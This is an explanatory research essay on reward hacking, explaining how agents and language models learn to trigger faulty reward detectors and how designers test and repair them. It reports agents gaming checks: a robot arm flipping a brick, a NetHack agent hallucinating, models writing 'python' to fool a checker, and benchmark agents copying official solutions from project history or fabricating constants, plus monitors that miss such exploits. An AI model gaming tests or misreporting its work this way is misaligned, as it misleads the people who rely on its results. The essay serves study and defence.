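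OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A detector for a story event such as "Ben picked up the cup" would also need help with depth if it relied on images, whether a person or a model judged them. A second camera at a right angle would show the gap between hand and cup. The detector could also check that the cup moves with the hand.

### The upturned brick

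Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, so they added shaping rewards for intermediate steps. Reaching the brick earned 0.125 points, grasping it 0.25, and stacking it 1.

The detector for grasping fired when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true only if the program measures the right point on the brick. Popov and colleagues report that, while they were designing the reward, the program measured the wrong point and the arm learned to flip the brick over.

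According to Krakovna and colleagues, this point was on the brick's underside. One of them later explained, in a reply to a reader, that the arm received a fixed reward for grasping once the underside was more than 3 cm up, though their post can give the impression that the reward increased with height. When the brick is upside down, its underside faces the ceiling, so a tall enough brick meets the condition while still resting on the table.

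Here the agent met the literal condition in an unintended way. The measurement was accurate, and the arm did nothing to disturb it. The designers chose the wrong point to measure, but that alone didn't set off the detector. The underside of an upright brick lies flat on the table, so the arm had to turn the brick over first.

Unlike the bucket, the flip earned less than the intended behaviour. The successful policies collected more than 100 points in a 150-step episode, so the rewards must have arrived at every step. An arm that flipped the brick by step 30 would earn 0.25 points for each of the remaining 120 steps, or 30 points, while one that stacked the bricks by step 70 would earn 80 points afterwards. The arm learned the flip because it was much easier to find. In another early version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping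 reward before the stacking reward began. The detector was right in that case, since the arm was holding the brick.

With the final rewards, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues mention the flip in one sentence and show it in a video, without counting how many agents learned it.

A detector for "Ben picked up the parcel" could avoid this fault by checking that Ben's fingers touch the parcel and no part of the parcel touches the table. Popov and colleagues' simulator already gave the agent the brick's position and orientation, so a program could have used the same data to reject an upturned brick.

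Later events in a story can also confirm earlier ones. The arm could hardly have stacked the brick without picking it up, and Ben can hardly hand Ann a parcel he has left on the table. A detector could withhold the reward for picking up the parcel until Ann has it. But the agent would then have to complete both steps before it earned anything, and Popov and colleagues added the grasping reward because their arm could not learn from such a distant goal.

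## Why training optimizes the detector and not the event

In each of the seven cases, a program determined when an agent earned reward. The table compares what the program read, how it could be wrong, and whether an agent learned to exploit the error.

| Case | What the detector reads | How it fired, or could fire, falsely | Did an agent learn this? | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery World | The action a character takes | Showing the gun counts as "John sees Sally" | The match was wrong before training; the agent may have learned to rely on it | Reading the agent's actions |
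| Story Shaping | Triples that a program draws from the game's text | A command that the game rejects might still add a triple | No reported case | The published rules leave it open |
| NetHack | The symbols the agent sees nearby | A hallucinated monster looks like the Oracle | Yes | Watching the trained agent play |
| Pokémon Red | Story flags in memory, and the Pokémon's health | Some flags count trainers whom the player never fought | No false flags, but agents learned to repeat real healing | Reading the game's code; counting heals |
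| Story generators | The verb class of the last event | Adoring a party counts as falling in love | Not shown | Reading the printed plots |
| Gaia2's judge | The agent's message to the user | A page of code counts as an answer | Yes | Code in the agent's messages |
| Tomato garden | How the tomatoes look to the agent | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Yes | A hidden score for real watering |

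Agents clearly learned to cause false firings in NetHack, Gaia2 and the tomato garden. In all three, the agent could change what the detector read, because the detector relied on the agent's own view of its world or text it wrote. The story generators also wrote the text that their detector read, but nobody has compared the endings before and after training. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Marco Pleines and colleagues, 2025) describes exploits of the reward for healing, not of the story flags.

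An agent can also satisfy a detector without changing the detector's input. The robot arm that turned over a Lego brick did so because its detector measured the wrong point on the brick, though it measured that point accurately.

These faults were not visible in the reward alone, because a false firing adds the same number to an agent's record as a real one. The hallucinating agent's 30% success rate therefore looked like rare progress on a very hard task.

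### Equal firings, equal credit

Let $d_t$ be 1 if the detector fires at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let each firing pay $w$ points. The agent's discounted reward for an episode is then

$$G = w \sum_t \gamma^t d_t$$

The event $E$ does not appear in this formula. The pharmacy robot earns $w\gamma^{60}$ whether it pays at step 60 or keys in a false sale at that step. Any two courses of action with the same detector firings at the same steps earn the same total, as long as any other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for each step, also match. Those parts don't depend on $E$ either.

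The training algorithm receives only these numbers. GRPO, the method behind several of the language-model experiments, compares each response with others to the same problem. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an *advantage* of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes four responses. One is correct, one is empty but fools the judge, and two are wrong and earn nothing. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct response and the empty one therefore both get an advantage of 1. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its false positives.

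Recording the event separately makes no difference unless the record affects the reward, which the hidden score in the tomato garden did not.

### Two ways to raise the firing rate

The chance that the detector fires in an episode has two parts, real firings and false ones:

$$P_\pi(D) = \underbrace{P_\pi(E)\,P_\pi(D \mid E)}_{\text{real firings}} + \underbrace{P_\pi(\text{not } E)\,P_\pi(D \mid \text{not } E)}_{\text{false firings}}$$

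Every one of these probabilities depends on the policy, which is why each has the subscript $\pi$. $P_\pi(E)$ is higher for a better explorer, who reaches the Oracle more often. The false positive rate, $P_\pi(D \mid \text{not } E)$, also changes with the policy. It is close to zero for a NetHack player who never hallucinates, but it was about 30% for the agent that learned to hallucinate.

The agent earns the same reward whether the detector fires correctly or falsely, so training can raise the firing rate by making either the event or false firings more common.

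Random errors are different because the agent can't influence them. Suppose the detector fires in a fixed share $f$ of the episodes without the event and misses a fixed share $m$ of those with it, whatever the agent does. The formula then reduces to

$$P_\pi(D) = f + (1 - f - m)\,P_\pi(E)$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, the firing rate is $0.2 + 0.7\,P_\pi(E)$, so the only way to raise it is to make the event happen more often. The factor $1 - f - m$, here 0.7, is called the Youden index. As long as it is positive, training still pushes towards the event, though more slowly than with a perfect detector.

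Language models can tolerate a lot of this kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives an average Youden index of 0.2. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. But a model from another family collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

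### A short false route

A false route can pay better than a real one simply because it is shorter. Suppose an agent can try one route per episode and earns 1 point if the detector fires at the end. The real route takes 200 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. The false route takes 20 steps and succeeds 30% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth

$$0.6 \times 0.99^{200} \approx 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.25$$

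The false route is worth about three times as much as the real one, although it succeeds half as often. Getting better at the real route would not change this, because that route would be worth only 0.13 even if it succeeded every time. The agent would do better with the real route only if the false route succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the discount factor. With no discounting, the real route is worth 0.6 and the false route 0.3. The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.996, so lowering it slightly below 1 can make the false route worth more.

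A false route can also win while paying less, if the agent finds it much earlier. In a simple model of training where the policy picks one route per episode, the push towards a route is the chance of picking it multiplied by how much more it pays than the average episode. Suppose there is no discounting, and an untrained agent tries the false route once in 100 episodes and the real one once in 10,000. The average episode then pays about 0.003 points, and the pushes are

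$$0.01 \times (0.3 - 0.003) \approx 0.003 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.0001 \times (0.6 - 0.003) \approx 0.00006$$

Training initially reinforces the false route about 50 times more strongly than the real one, even though the real one gives twice the reward. As the agent takes the false route more often, it also has fewer episodes left in which to discover the real one. The robot arm's upturned brick fits this pattern.

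### Why a good record is no guarantee

Suppose researchers test a detector on 1,000 episodes from an agent that hasn't learned the false route in the previous example. The detector fires correctly 50 times, fires falsely once, and misses no events. About 98% of its firings are correct, so it looks very good. The table shows what happens as the agent learns the false route.

| Policy | Real firings | False firings | Share of firings that are real |
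|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| False route in a tenth of episodes | 45 | about 31 | 59% |
| False route in every episode | 0 | 300 | 0% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its false positive rate rises from 1 in 950 episodes to 300 in 1,000, so the rate depends on more than the detector. The agent's average reward also rises almost sixfold, so someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

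Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured a shift like this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in a checker. They trained language models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The true answers are easy to calculate, so they could track the models' real accuracy while a faulty checker supplied the rewards. One faulty checker also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave, because they had learned to give close ones.

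Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes before training, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. They suggest that the one-sided checker steadily pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

There is less evidence about errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. No model in that study was trained against the checker, so the stronger models' mistakes may simply have been harder to spot.

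### When training exploits a false positive

Many detectors make mistakes that no agent exploits. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The agent has to reach the trigger and gain more from it than from its other options.

Egashira and colleagues tested several triggers on their sums. One checker rewarded any output that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was right, and another did the same for "Certainly". The table gives the share of new problems that two models solved after training with each checker.

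| What earned reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct answers only | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers and a random half of wrong ones | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Correct answers and those within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Correct answers and any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Correct answers and any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

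Rewarding a random half of all wrong answers did little harm, but rewarding a single word could destroy nearly all of a model's ability to add.

The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly solved the sum as usual. Once every response contained the word, every response earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and the models stopped improving. With "python", the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Training had reinforced this way of answering, even though it was nearly always wrong. In one example, the correct answer is 79.637 and the model gave −33.054.

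Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of all outputs that contain the trigger, calculated with an exact checker. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, including these four.

| Phrase that earned reward | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
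|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite results. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common at the start. Correct answers spread faster than the phrase did, and the model stopped using it.

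How often the trigger is rewarded also matters. Egashira and colleagues changed the "python" checker to accept only some of the wrong outputs containing the word. When it accepted 80% of them, learning was much slower but did not fail completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger and learned almost as well as with an exact checker. The paper shows this in a graph but gives no final accuracy or explanation.

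Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low. But this can't be the whole explanation, because conditional advantage depends only on the exact checker's verdicts, not on how often the trigger is rewarded. More likely, correct answers eventually earned more reward than the trigger. Using a trigger that works half the time earns about 0.5 points per output, while solving 86% of the sums earns 0.86. At first, when the models solved only about 20%, the trigger would have earned more, so the models must have improved at the sums before many of their outputs contained "python".

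A model that never triggers a fault in the checker can't exploit it. Egashira and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen that already followed instructions. It never wrote "python", so the fault had no effect and the model learned as if the checker were exact.

The NetHack agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the task reward alone likewise could not find the hallucination trick. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) repeats their suggestion that the second reward improved exploration enough for an agent to find it.

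Training does not always teach a model to exploit the errors it can reach. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines tests for computer programs that accept some wrong solutions because of accidental faults, not planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaky tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on other problems, and that false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. One possible reason is that the faults differ from task to task, so getting a wrong program past one set of tests doesn't teach the model a habit that works on the next.

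Agents can also learn to avoid the cases that a detector misses. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to do its sums in Chinese. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language identification program to misidentify the language. Both models became better at the sums, but they also changed their behaviour in ways that only the detector required.

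### A definition of reward hacking

These experiments show when training does exploit an error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, instead asked when it could. *Reward hacking* is a common name for specification gaming, and their definition compares two reward functions. Here one pays for the detector firing and the other for the event itself. Let $J_D(\pi)$ and $J_E(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect from each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

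$$J_D(\pi) < J_D(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_E(\pi) > J_E(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the detector's reward and lowers the event's. The earlier example meets this definition because switching from the real route to the false one raises the detector's reward from 0.08 to 0.25 and lowers the event's from 0.08 to 0.

Their main theorem shows that this is hard to avoid. If an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value and so provides no training signal. The theorem also applies to any smaller set that contains some policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible with the detector therefore doesn't help.

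The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small change in the counts will raise one and lower the other.

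Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must make a definite choice about whether to clean each room, this pair of values and rewards is unhackable, because cleaning more of the rewarded rooms never leaves the owner worse off overall.

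Now suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the kitchen, which earns no reward but is worth 1 point to the owner. Another cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, which earns 0.6 points and is worth 0.6 to the owner. The second policy earns more reward even though the owner prefers the first, so the reward is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that behave differently allows some useful unhackable reward, but most training methods adjust probabilities continuously, so the policies they can reach are not a finite set.

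By this definition, nearly every imperfect detector is hackable, so we learn little about how dangerous a particular detector is by calling it hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts cases that hardly matter. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes will not solve climate change, but if it could, a policy of doing that instead of washing dishes would have a low dishwashing reward and a very high true value.

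*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* discusses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to rewards that track the true reward under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy at the real task. The detector with the 98% record would qualify, because its firings track the event closely while the ordinary agent is acting, but the policy with the most reward never brings about the event.

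### Does the agent want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout), argues against assuming that a trained agent wants the detector to fire. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

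Turner's example is an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The agent may later learn that the button causes the reward. But training has never strengthened any interest in the button, so the agent has no particular reason to seize it. In his account, reward shapes an agent's habits during training and does not have to become its goal.

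Turner disputes the argument that training should produce an agent that seeks reward because it selects for agents that earn a lot of it. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't generally make that their aim. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as much.

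Turner also points out that algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy only under conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action often enough. So "optimizes" here means that training pushes a policy towards more firings of the detector, though it may never reach the policy with the most. For example, the Qwen model that never wrote "python" missed an easy way to earn full reward.

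In a later post, Turner considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins and may already have thoughts about earning it that training can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimizers spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, which he agrees happens often. He adds that researchers have no reliable way to tell why a model took an action, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

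Others disagree about how widely the objection applies. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an argument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner wrote mainly about methods like REINFORCE, but the Robbery World agent used Q-learning, so its choices depend on predicted reward and the objection fits it less well.

Turner's objection doesn't undermine the argument about detectors, because that argument is about what training makes more likely, not what an agent wants. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, that is still true when the detector fires by mistake. The NetHack agent could become more likely to eat yellow molds and then stand quietly beside monsters without having any idea of reward or of a detector. The objection does rule out inferring from this behaviour that the agent was seeking the reward itself.

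If someone changed the detector to stop counting hallucinations and didn't train the agent further, an agent with learned habits would keep eating yellow molds, while a reward optimizer that knew about the change would look for another way to set the detector off. Klissarov and colleagues trained their agents for the sober version of the task on its new reward, so their results don't show which kind of agent the original was.

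## Testing a detector before and after training

Designers can check a detector for false firings before training and again after an agent has trained. For example, the simplest detector for "the customer pays for the prescription" is a single predicate that is true when the pharmacy's till records a sale at the medicine's price.

### Building the payment detector

This predicate can be true in several situations where the robot has not paid for the medicine:

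- The robot keys the sale into the till.
- Another customer buys something at the same price.
- The robot buys shampoo at that price and steals the medicine.
- The pharmacist rings up the medicine, but the robot's card is declined.
- The robot pays, then takes its money back out of the till.

The designers can add conditions on what happened before the sale, what happens during it, and what remains true afterwards, but each condition also rules out some real payments.

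| Added condition | False firing it prevents | Real payment it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before: a pharmacist opened the sale | The robot keys in a sale | The robot pays at a self-service checkout |
| During: the sale lists this prescription's number | The robot buys shampoo | The pharmacist types in the price by hand |
| During: the robot's purse loses the price and the till gains it | Another customer pays, or the card is declined | The robot pays by card |
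| After: when the robot leaves, the sale still stands and the robot has taken nothing from the till | The robot takes its money back | The pharmacy refunds the robot because it supplied the wrong dose |

The detector doesn't require the robot to be holding the medicine, because a customer who pays today and collects tomorrow has still paid. Collecting the medicine is a separate event and can have its own detector.

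The detector counts a payment only if it meets all four conditions, so the misses add up. If each condition independently missed 5% of real payments, together they would miss $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. The last condition also delays the reward until the robot leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 30 steps to the door, a reward of 1 point is worth 0.74 at the time of payment.

If a detector misses card payments, this hardly matters for a robot that also has cash, because it will learn to use the cash. But a robot that has only a card can never earn the reward for paying, so it has no reason to prefer paying to theft. Harrison and Riedl's agents likewise stole when buying the drugs earned no reward.

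### Searching for false firings before training

The table covers only tricks that somebody thought of, which was also a limit of the altered actions used to test the Gaia2 verifier. Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an early method that lets a program search for other ones. Their reward comes from a neural network that learns from a person's judgments, and the program asks that person about behaviour that no agent has yet carried out. The method, called ReQueST, works as follows:

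1. A program learns a simulator from recordings of past behaviour. It predicts what each action will lead to.
2. The program searches the simulator for sequences of actions worth asking about. Some are sequences that the current reward model scores very highly. Others have very low scores, are unlike anything seen before, or make several copies of the reward model disagree.
3. A person watches these imagined sequences and labels them with the rewards they deserve.
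4. The program retrains the reward model on the labels and searches again.

The high-scoring sequences are the most useful for finding false positives. If the reward model scores a sequence high and the person scores it low, the program has found a false positive before any agent could learn to exploit it.

The same search would work for the payment detector, except that the designers would edit its conditions instead of retraining a network. The search might find this trick. The pharmacist rings up the prescription, and the robot puts its money on the counter. Another customer puts down the same amount for something else. The pharmacist mistakes that money for the robot's, puts it in the till and completes the robot's sale. The robot then picks up its own money and leaves. All four conditions hold, because a pharmacist opened the sale, the sale lists the prescription's number, the purse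 lost the price and the till gained it, and the sale still stands with nothing taken from the till. A person watching would see that the robot hadn't paid. The designers could then require the purse to be lighter when the robot leaves, but the detector would miss a real payment if the robot then withdrew cash from a machine by the door.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task and a car racing game. They report that it corrected reward hacking before the agent acted in the real environment, and that the reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states. They plot the model's false-positive rate beside those of two baselines but don't state the rates in the text. The tests also used simulated people, who never tired or misread a clip.

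ReQueST was designed mainly for safety. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the example of a robot that should not have to drive into a ditch to learn that ditches are bad. But the search can find only what the simulator can represent. If every recording shows customers keeping away from the till, the simulator may be unable to predict what happens when a robot presses the keys.

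Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, point out that ReQueST's repeated searches need a lot of computing and keep the person waiting to answer questions. In their method, the user instead spends a few minutes exploring the learned simulator, where they can safely crash a simulated car. The user then compares pairs of clips and may give a safety reason for preferring one. In the paper's example, a preference counts as 1 if the other clip was unsafe and 0.75 if it was merely worse.

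This significantly reduced the computation needed and sometimes improved the driving. The drawback for the payment detector is that a person would probably act out an ordinary theft and might never think of the trick with the money on the counter. A search for high scores could find that trick without anyone thinking of it first.

Developers can also have a language model look for ways to game a detector. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model tries to pass a task's checks dishonestly and another changes the checks to stop it. A third confirms that honest solutions still pass, which guards against missed events. The system found that a model given only the task description could dishonestly pass 16% of 1,968 tasks. On one benchmark, its repairs reduced successful attacks from 62% to zero.

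### Sampling firings from the trained policy

A detector that passes these tests still needs checking after training, because its error rate can rise as the policy changes. This happened in the earlier example of the false route.

Measuring how often an agent uses an exploit before training is not enough to predict what it will do later. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models could cheat on programming problems, and noted the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were exploits. Some models that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

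Deng and colleagues built a simulator of this process from ten runs of a small model. It predicted the typical turning point for a larger model under new settings with an average error of 11.3%. Designers could use such a forecast to decide when to start checking more closely, but it covers only exploits they can already detect.

To check for the others, a reviewer can draw firings at random from recordings of the trained agent and see whether the event took place. Suppose the reviewer examines 100 firings of the payment detector and finds a real payment every time. If a share $p$ of all firings were false, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

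$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

If none of 100 sampled firings is false, the 95% upper bound on the share of false firings is about 3%, because with a higher share, more than 95% of such samples would include at least one false firing. For larger samples with no false firings, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so getting it below 1% takes 299 firings.

Luo and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious. When a sample of $n$ firings contains no false ones, the interval's upper limit is $z^2/(n + z^2)$ with $z = 1.96$, which gives 3.7% for 100 firings.

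Neither bound covers payments that the detector missed, because the sample includes only cases where it fired. To find missed payments, the reviewer would have to check errands where the detector did not fire. The bounds also apply only to the policy and pharmacies in the sample. The reviewer needs a new sample if the agent trains for another week or moves to a shop with a different till.

The calculation assumes that the firings are independent. A hundred firings from one afternoon might all involve the same pharmacist, and the reviewer might learn little more from them than from a few. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer noticed only half of the false firings, the bound would rise to about 5.9%, and a reviewer who saw only footage from the robot's own camera might notice none.

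Even if only 3 per cent of a detector's firings are false, a million firings will produce 30,000 false rewards. Further training could reinforce whatever caused them.

Sampling works best when false firings are common. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut and was rewarded by a model that judged images. The model reported success too early, and the robot collected more and more reward without completing the task. A reviewer who checked even one reported success would have found it false.

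### An audit of unearned passes

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did a large-scale check of this kind, examining 3,810 recordings in which language-model agents passed tasks from five benchmarks, mostly in programming and tool use. A benchmark's automatic test corresponds to the detector, and a pass to the detector firing.

They gave each pass one of three labels. A *legitimate* pass reflects the ability the task was meant to test. An *unearned violation* requires evidence of a specific way of getting around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. Any other pass without the intended ability is *unearned*, which often means the test was too weak.

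In one violation, an agent searched a software project's history, found the official solution and copied it almost line for line. In another, the user had revealed the first six characters of the right answer, and the agent invented a constant that produced a result beginning with those characters. By contrast, an agent that wrote seven working tests but put them in the wrong file received the plain unearned label. Nothing suggested it had chosen the file to fool the grader.

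With the payment detector, it would be a violation for a robot to knowingly key in a false sale. A robot would get an unearned pass if it left without paying, unaware that another customer's purchase had set off the detector.

A program first searched each recording for warning signs, such as access to the project's history. One language model then chose a label, a second challenged it, and a third settled any disagreement. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. Each percentage is a share of the tasks that the model passed in the comparison set.

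| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4.2% |

The two labels show differences between models that a single rate would hide. About 30% of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes were unearned, compared with 24.5% of Opus 4.7's. But nearly all of Codex's unearned passes lacked evidence of exploitation, while all of Opus's were violations. On the other four benchmarks, no model had a violation rate above 13%.

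Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in violations among the newest models to better behavior. Most of the fall came from fewer agents copying solutions from project histories, and the models did not all have the same access to those histories or to the internet. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the change for Fable. On the 36 tasks that both versions passed, Fable 5 had violations in 24 and Fable 5.1 in four. Astra had no observed violations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.85%.

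The percentages make the labels look more certain than they are. Two of the researchers labelled 39 recordings independently and agreed on 31, and the same researcher was harsher in every disagreement. The language models matched the agreed label in all 31 cases, but these were the clearer ones.

Some violations also look more like carelessness than gaming. One agent needed the date of a malaria study, acknowledged that the study it had found was about Ebola, and used that study's date anyway. That acknowledgment met the audit's requirement for awareness, but the agent doesn't seem to have exploited any weakness in the grader.

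Evidence that an agent chose deliberately often comes from what it wrote while it worked. A pharmacy robot that writes nothing would leave much less evidence, so a reviewer would have to infer its reasons from its actions.

### Telling exploitation from honest failure

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) avoids the question of intention by testing whether a suspicious action raised the score. His agents had to record deliveries for a set of orders. They could see their score, the share of orders on their list marked complete. A hidden check counted how many required orders they had recorded correctly.

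A gap between the two shows that the visible score is wrong, but not why. Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted episodes, each with six required orders. He removes the effect of any known trick from the final state and recalculates the visible score.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Private check | Visible score without the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, three of them wrongly, and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
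| Recorded three correctly and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded three correctly and removed the others from its list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first agent's score stayed the same because it had made honest mistakes and there was no trick to remove. The other two agents' scores fell because they depended on the tricks. A drop in score doesn't show that an agent meant to cheat, since a confused agent might remove orders from its list by accident.

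A reviewer can test the payment detector in a similar way, by replaying an errand without the robot's key presses on the till and checking whether the detector still fires. If it doesn't, the robot's own entry produced the reward. If it still fires but nobody paid for the robot's items, the detector has a different fault, perhaps a condition that another customer's purchase can satisfy.

Kezendirane also tested whether language models could tell the difference by reading a record of the agent's actions. The 60 episodes with a small agent included 14 attempts at a known trick and 35 honest failures.

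| Monitor | Attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, strict list of tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Same model, tricks defined by their effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tricks defined by their effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, the small model either accused many honest agents or missed most of the tricks. Gemini did better, but 14 attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The fixed rules caught everything partly because Kezendirane used the same two rules to decide what counted as an attempt.

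He then used scripted episodes to test an exploit that none of the rules or prompts mentioned. An agent that has completed two of its four required orders scores 0.5. If it adds two irrelevant orders to its list and completes them, its score rises to 4/6, or about 0.67. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes. It usually identified the extra orders but didn't classify them as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

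With the same record of actions, the small model flagged all 25 and none of the 25 honest failures. But every explanation it gave included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who relied on them would have repaired the wrong part of the scoring rule.

### What testing and repairs cost

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each firing would need about ten hours to check the 299 required for a 1% bound, and would have to start again after further training or a change to the detector. A language model can label the firings first, as in Luo and colleagues' audit, but people then need to check its labels.

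A repair may also block only the exploit that somebody found. In one programming task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected solution in the project's history. The original exploit failed when they replayed it, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and one of seven new attempts found it. They therefore recommend running fresh agents after every repair, as well as replaying the original exploit. The NetHack detector's ban on hallucination would need the same tests.

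Retraining a learned detector has a similar limit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected responses that had exploited a reward model and trained a new reward model to prefer better responses. The policy then trained with the new model exploited it too, mostly in different ways. Its reward kept rising while its results on a separate test improved and then declined.

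Changing the reward rule sometimes encourages the opposite behaviour. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes language models rewarded for the correct steps in their solutions to mathematics problems. When the reward included the average score per step, the models split simple operations into many tiny steps. When another rule divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step. A pharmacy detector that rewarded every payment could similarly teach a robot to hand over its coins one at a time.

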